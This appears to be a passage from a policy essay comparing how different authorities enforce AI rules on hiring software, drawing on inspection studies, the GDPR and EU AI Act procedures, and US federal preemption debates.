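No two AI authorities take turns examining the same deployers, and there is no standard rating for comparing their judgments. The closest equivalent is the New York State Comptroller's review of companies that the city agency had already checked under the city's hiring law, but it covered one city and only companies that had published an audit.

The study is most useful for AI because it shows that trained officials who follow the same manual can still enforce the same rule differently. Its explanations could plausibly apply to AI too. For example, an attorney general may hesitate to sue a large local employer during a recession, and an agency that doubles its staff without teaching them about AI may not improve much.

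The gaps in AI enforcement are probably wider than those in banking. Bank examiners visit every bank on a schedule, so the study measured disagreement between examiners who had all inspected banks. Many AI enforcers wait for complaints and never examine most deployers. The consequences for the public are harder to predict, because a bank failure is visible and costly to the bank's owners, while an employer may lose nothing by wrongly rejecting good applicants.

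More new banks also opened in or moved to states with relatively lenient supervisors. This somewhat supports the idea that businesses seek leniency, but a bank can choose where to get its charter, unlike an employer under a hiring law.

### The value of a second enforcer

State inspectors check American nursing homes against federal standards, and federal inspectors revisit some of the homes within weeks. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, examined 976 of these repeat inspections from 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, the state had missed at least one serious problem, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70%, it had missed a less serious one. Federal inspectors found missed serious problems in at least a quarter of their visits in nine states, but in none of their visits in seven others. The homes were not a representative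 sample, so these figures can't give the rate for all inspections. GAO later reported a rate of 12.3% for 2008.

How much a second enforcer adds depends on how independent it is from the first. If two inspectors each find 60% of serious faults, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, together they find 84%. If both use the same method, the second may add almost nothing. For example, two states that test a hiring tool only on applicants who stated their sex would both miss discrimination against those who left the question blank.

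Overlap also uses up inspections. Suppose an agency can carry out 100 inspections, every deployer has one serious fault, and each inspection has a 60% chance of finding it. Inspecting 100 deployers once would find about 60 faults, while inspecting 50 deployers twice would find about 42. Where most deployers have never been inspected, as with AI in hiring, first inspections are the better use of money. Repeating inspections for a small sample is still worth doing, because it shows how good the first inspector is.

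Variety in enforcement has value if local officials know things that a central office doesn't. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study that found banks took more risk after supervisory offices closed. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between a bank and its supervisor. Haselmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Europe, where the central supervisor treated banks more equally but had less information about them.

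Differences between states also let researchers compare policies, as supporters of federalism argue. But the comparison requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the enforcer. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reported that the share of homes with recorded serious deficiencies ranged from about 6% in one state to about 54% in another, and treated the spread as a sign of inconsistent inspection. Someone choosing a home could easily have mistaken these figures for a ranking of states by safety.

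### What incident records can show

Records of AI incidents also depend on how many cases each state discovers. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 applicants in a strict state, which discovers 40% of its cases, and 200 in a lax state, which discovers 5%. The records then show 40 incidents in the strict state and 10 in the lax one, so the safer state looks four times as dangerous.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely largely on news reports. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but their counts by state or country mostly reflect where journalists work, which companies interest them and which harms are visible. They rarely include a rejected job application, but would include a death such as Elaine Herzberg's in Tempe almost wherever it happened.

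Incidents are also hard to assign to one place. A company in Texas may use a model from California to reject an applicant in Ohio, and a database may list the incident under any of the three states. To test whether weak enforcement causes harm, a researcher needs to know which authority was responsible for the deployer's conduct at the time, and how many decisions the system made in each place so that incident rates can be calculated.

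Compulsory reporting helps with some of this. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported to the authority of the country where they happened, which should at least make the location clear. Reporting habits will still differ between countries, as the gap between Dutch and Italian reports of data breaches suggests. Comparisons between countries will be most reliable for deaths and severe injuries, which are hard to hide, but these are too rare in most uses of AI to reveal a difference.

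### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would vary the strength of enforcement separately from its evenness. Several states with the same rule on hiring software could divide their territory into pairs of similar areas and randomly assign each pair to one of three plans.

| Plan | Employers inspected in first area | Employers inspected in second area | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
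| Even | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uneven | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Weak | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Comparing harm under the weak and even plans would measure the effect of weak enforcement, and comparing harm under the uneven and even plans would directly test the fourth premise. The authorities would have to announce the chance of inspection in each area, because employers can respond only to enforcement they expect.

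Researchers independent of the enforcers would then measure harm the same way everywhere, for example by sending employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity. They would also track whether employers moved jobs to the uninspected areas, and whether employers hiring in both areas of a pair changed their tool in both. The results would show which row of the two-state example was closest to the truth.

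The study would need about 3,800 employers under each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% of employers used a discriminatory tool under the even plan and 12% did under the uneven one. It would need more in practice, because employers in the same area tend to resemble one another. Deliberately leaving some areas without inspections would also draw objections, though many places have none now, and the authorities could still investigate complaints there. Random assignment is feasible, since Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a large trial of federal inspections at some of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States.

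Colorado may provide a cheaper, partial test in 2027. If its AI law takes effect while the court order still prevents enforcement, researchers could check whether the same employers give applicants the required notices before and after the attorney general regains the power to enforce it. The law would stay the same, so a sudden improvement would probably come from enforcement. Researchers could also check those employers' job adverts in other states at the same time to see whether enforcement in Colorado changed what they did elsewhere.

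## Ways to close the gaps between enforcers

Researchers may learn from Colorado in 2027 whether employers obey an AI law before anyone can enforce it, but governments are already choosing remedies. Some remedies make enforcement more even, while others stop companies from exploiting the gaps. A rule that stops a company from changing its regulator does nothing for job applicants in a city whose inspectors never look for violations. More inspectors would help those applicants even if no employer ever moved to avoid enforcement.

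### Changing the legal tie

If a law's coverage depends on where the affected person lives, a company can't avoid it without giving up customers or applicants. New York City could apply Local Law 144 to every applicant who lives in the city, wherever the job is. An employer then couldn't avoid the law by assigning its remote jobs to an office in Newark. But a small firm in Idaho that considered one applicant from Brooklyn would need a bias audit, unless the city exempted employers with few local applicants.

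In Europe the same change would end the one-stop-shop. Each data protection authority could act for its own residents, so a slow lead authority could no longer delay the others. But a company with users in all thirty countries could face thirty investigations of one product and contradictory orders about how to redesign it. Some of those authorities are also too small to take on Google alone.

A smaller change would be to freeze competence, so that the authority that opened a case would keep it even if the company later acquired a main establishment elsewhere. Under that rule, the Court of Rome could not have annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI for lack of competence. But authorities might rush to open cases just to keep them, and a company that had settled in Dublin could spend years answering to a dozen other authorities about the same conduct.

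A better cut-off might be the day an authority formally notifies the company of the alleged violations, because the authority has to do some work on the case first. Italy notified OpenAI 20 days before Ireland became the lead authority, so it would have kept the case under either version. A fixed date also addresses the Court of Rome's concern that judges shouldn't have to examine the substance of a case to find out who can decide it.

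### Money, experts and joint investigations

Extra capacity addresses the first premise, that authorities enforce with different intensity. The GDPR and the AI Act both require countries to give their authorities adequate resources, but neither sets an amount. A minimum budget per inhabitant would be simple but would send money to the wrong places. Ireland's data protection authority had €29.12 million in 2025, which is about €5.40 for each person in Ireland but 6 cents for each person in the EU.

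A funding formula based on the number of people affected would be fairer, but other countries would have to help pay for the Irish authority, and their taxpayers might object. More money would also do little where an authority is reluctant to act, which may be true of the Dutch regulator.

Sharing experts is cheaper than having each authority hire its own. The AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members can help national authorities, possibly for a fee, so a small country doesn't need its own specialist in testing hiring models. But an authority has to ask for expert help, and New York's consumer department rarely did.

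Authorities can also investigate together. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google stored the locations of people who had switched off a setting called Location History. Forty state attorneys general, led by Oregon and Nebraska, investigated jointly, and in November 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million and explain its tracking more clearly. European consumer groups also began complaining about Google's location tracking in 2018, but the Irish authority didn't fine the company until September 2026. The comparison is rough, because a settlement is quicker than a formal decision that has to survive an appeal, but it suggests that a joint investigation by many authorities needn't take longer than an investigation by one.

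Joint cases work best where states have similar laws, as they do on consumer protection. Colorado's attorney general would find few partners for a case under the state's AI law. Forty attorneys general are also unlikely to bring a joint case over one hospital's software. A state that contributes no staff to a joint case may still collect a share of the money recovered.

Joint sweeps suit ordinary deployers better. In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly checked whether businesses were honouring browser signals that opt users out of the sale of their personal data. The AI Act allows joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries. Medical device certifiers already face similar joint inspections by experts from different countries.

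### Deadlines for data protection authorities

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, other authorities can overrule a lenient draft decision from Ireland, but they can't make Ireland produce a draft. In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that binds the authorities to common steps and deadlines. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that differences in national procedures had hindered the system.

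Complaints will have to meet the same admissibility test wherever people file them, according to CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*. The authority that receives a complaint must assess it quickly and pass it to the lead authority, which normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 27 in the most complex cases. Under a simplified procedure, the limit is 12 months.

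The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but it covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). The new deadlines will therefore not apply to the 53 cross-border inquiries that Ireland had open at the end of 2025. If they had applied to the first complaints about Google's location tracking, a draft would have been due by early 2021, more than five years before the fine.

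A faster procedure won't necessarily be stricter. Authorities will be able to close a complaint early if the alleged violation has already stopped, though the complainant can object (Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement*). This frees staff for cases in which people are still at risk. But a company might break the rules until somebody complains, then stop and avoid a fine, much as it can under a cure period in Texas.

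noyb argued during the negotiations that the deadlines were too long and the procedure too complicated. Somebody also has to hold the authorities to their deadlines. People can already take an authority to court if it fails to handle their complaint, but few can afford to without an organisation like noyb behind them.

### Letting affected people sue

A private right of action adds enforcers that no legislature has to fund. It also weakens the third premise, because a deployer gains less by moving to a state with an inactive attorney general if applicants there can sue.

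One private lawsuit can cover the whole country. Derek Mobley, who says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued the company for discrimination in 2023. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. Workday denies the allegations. The lawsuit is against the software provider, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, and it relies on a federal law that people in every state can use.

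Private lawsuits depend heavily on people knowing that software was involved. Suppose an employer's tool unlawfully rejects 200 applicants, and 5% of those who know about the tool would sue. If each applicant has a 2% chance of finding out, the chance of at least one lawsuit is about 18%. If notices raise each applicant's chance of finding out to 50%, a lawsuit is almost certain. An agency that enforces the duty to send notices therefore makes private lawsuits much more effective.

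The main drawback of a right to sue is litigation that does little for the people harmed. Facebook's $650 million settlement over its photo-tagging feature paid about 1.6 million people in Illinois roughly $400 each, while their lawyers received $97.5 million. Fear of such claims has also led companies to withhold products from the state. The right can also be weak because many companies require people to accept private arbitration, which usually rules out group claims.

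Congress has considered combining this right with preemption. The American Privacy Rights Act, proposed in 2024, would have displaced similar state laws while letting people sue companies and their service providers, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). It never became law.

### How the AI Act divides enforcement

Moving enforcement to one authority removes the differences between authorities and the chance to choose among them. The EU has done this for part of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties of companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. But national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including the duties of deployers.

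Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't put the country of a company's headquarters in charge. Suppose French officials find that a hiring tool breaks the Act, and its maker doesn't fix it:

1. France restricts the tool on its own market and informs the Commission and the other countries.
2. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice.
3. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries have to act against the tool too.
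4. If somebody objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months.

One strict authority can therefore start a process that protects people across the EU. But the procedure concerns faulty products, so if a French employer misuses a tool that works properly, the case stays with the French authority.

EU countries were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Spain created a new AI agency, Italy relied on its existing cybersecurity and digital agencies, and Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen regulators. No one appears to have published a count of how many of the 27 countries had both named and funded their authorities by late 2026. Funding matters because a named authority may still lack resources, as in New York City, which gave the enforcer of its hiring law no new money or experts.

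### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a new regulation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of high-risk duties as the regulation's most consequential change. Duties for hiring software and similar systems now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. This gives national authorities 16 more months to recruit staff, but they have few duties to enforce against employers in the meantime. Countries also have until August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

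The Omnibus also centralised some supervision. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). These powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). There are exceptions that national authorities still supervise, including the systems of border authorities and financial institutions, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

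The AI Office supervises a recruitment assistant that Google builds on its own Gemini model, while national authorities supervise one that a start-up in Lyon builds on Gemini. A company could therefore change its supervisor by changing whose model it uses. This arbitrage looks unattractive, because a company that left the AI Office's supervision would answer to the authorities of every country where it sold the product.

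A central enforcer can also be slow. The Commission alone already enforces the largest platforms' main duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. That was much faster than Ireland's case on Google's location tracking, but no national authority could have stepped in if the Commission had dropped the case against X.

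Companies that want leniency from a central enforcer have only one office to lobby. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to European fines on American technology companies, so it has a reason for restraint that a national agency may lack. The European Parliament says the Commission will give the AI Office adequate resources, but national authorities received a similar promise under the GDPR.

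### Federal floors, ceilings and bans

In the United States, the debate about centralising is mostly about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption could address the second premise by leaving deployers no state with lighter rules to move to, but its effect on applicants depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose one state requires employers to audit hiring software and offer a human review, while another has no AI law. Congress could do one of three things.

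| Federal choice | Applicant in the strict state | Applicant in the state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|
| A floor that requires an audit | Keeps the audit and the review | Gains an audit |
| A ceiling that requires an audit | Keeps the audit, loses the review | Gains an audit |
| A ban on state AI rules, with no federal rule | Loses both | Gains nothing |

Congress came closest to banning state AI laws outright in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of a budget bill. The Washington State Attorney General's Office objected that the moratorium would remove state protections without a viable federal framework to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill that July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

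### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some federal broadband money to states that have them. It asked other agencies to consider giving certain grants only to states that either have no such law or promise not to enforce it.

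Under that last condition, a state could keep its AI law and accept the grant, but stop enforcing the law for as long as the money lasted. Employers would still have duties under the statute, but much less reason to meet them.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's first AI law, but the state replaced that law before any court ruled on it. In August 2026 the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026), and the following month a judge refused to block the ban. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for listing onerous laws and still hadn't published the list when Jenner & Block wrote about the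 Colorado case that spring.

### Bills in Congress

Most proposals since then have been about companies that build advanced models. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have kept state laws on using models but, for three years, displaced those on developing them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

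As introduced in July, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have displaced less state law. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. States could not have imposed new duties on these developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but could still have regulated deployers. On 19 November Trahan announced that the clause restricting states would instead set a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported.

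In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control the House. But any law must survive a veto from a president who wants light rules, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, an employer's duties to job applicants would still differ between Colorado and Texas.

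State attorneys general want a federal law too, but not one that removes their powers. In November 2025, attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately while keeping the states' ability to oversee the industry. Minnesota's Keith Ellison, one of the 26, added that the law must not preempt state rules and should let attorneys general enforce federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026)).

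### The arguments over preemption

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national standards instead of fifty state ones, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Supporters mainly argue that a patchwork of laws is expensive, especially for start-ups. If each new state law cost a company $30,000 to understand and apply, ten would cost $300,000. That is 15% of annual revenue for a start-up earning $2 million and 0.03% for a company earning $1 billion.

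The concern about small companies is fair, but Congress could also help them by exempting small businesses or asking states to use the same form of notice. The FRONTIER Act would save most start-ups very little, because its audit requirement applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. CCIA's chief economist expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also does not measure how much harm the displaced laws would have prevented.

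Supporters of federal preemption also object that a large state can set rules for people who never voted for its legislators. The White House proposed in March 2026 that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument is stronger for models than for their uses, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for California, but an employer can treat its Californian applicants differently. Courts may not strike down state laws on this ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the farms it affected were in other states.

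Opponents fear a period with neither state nor federal protection. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, criticised the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would have displaced state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to establish. ARI also warned that courts might read the clause displacing state laws broadly enough to cover laws that protect patients and consumers. The change to a floor should remove much of the first problem, because stricter state laws would stay in force while the auditors were being established.

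A federal ceiling would also end some useful state experiments before anyone knew which worked. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states trying a variety of approaches to AI legislation. A federal floor would let them continue, but it would also keep most of the compliance costs that preemption's supporters in industry want to remove.

### Whether one rule brings even enforcement

A uniform rule would leave the differences in interpretation, capacity and willingness that separate Europe's data protection authorities under the GDPR.

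Even a single national body can apply the same rule very differently from case to case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reports that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Applicants could not choose their judge, so they could not exploit the difference, but their protection still depended on who handled the case.

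A national enforcer can also stop acting everywhere at once. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to claims that a practice is discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close such complaints by the end of September. Federal law still prohibited these practices in every state, but applicants rejected by biased software could no longer expect the agency to pursue their complaints. State offices could still act, as Massachusetts did that July in its settlement with Earnest.

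Several enforcers can enforce the same rule. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told Congress that the best framework would preempt state authority in most areas and let attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). The FRONTIER Act would similarly let attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

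Letting state attorneys general enforce federal rules works well for advanced models. A developer sells much the same product everywhere, so one determined attorney general can force a change that helps people in all fifty states. It works less well for hiring. If an employer in Ohio breaks a federal hiring rule and Ohio's attorney general does not act, Colorado's attorney general may have no Colorado applicants to sue for. The Ohio applicant would then need a federal agency willing to act or a right to sue.
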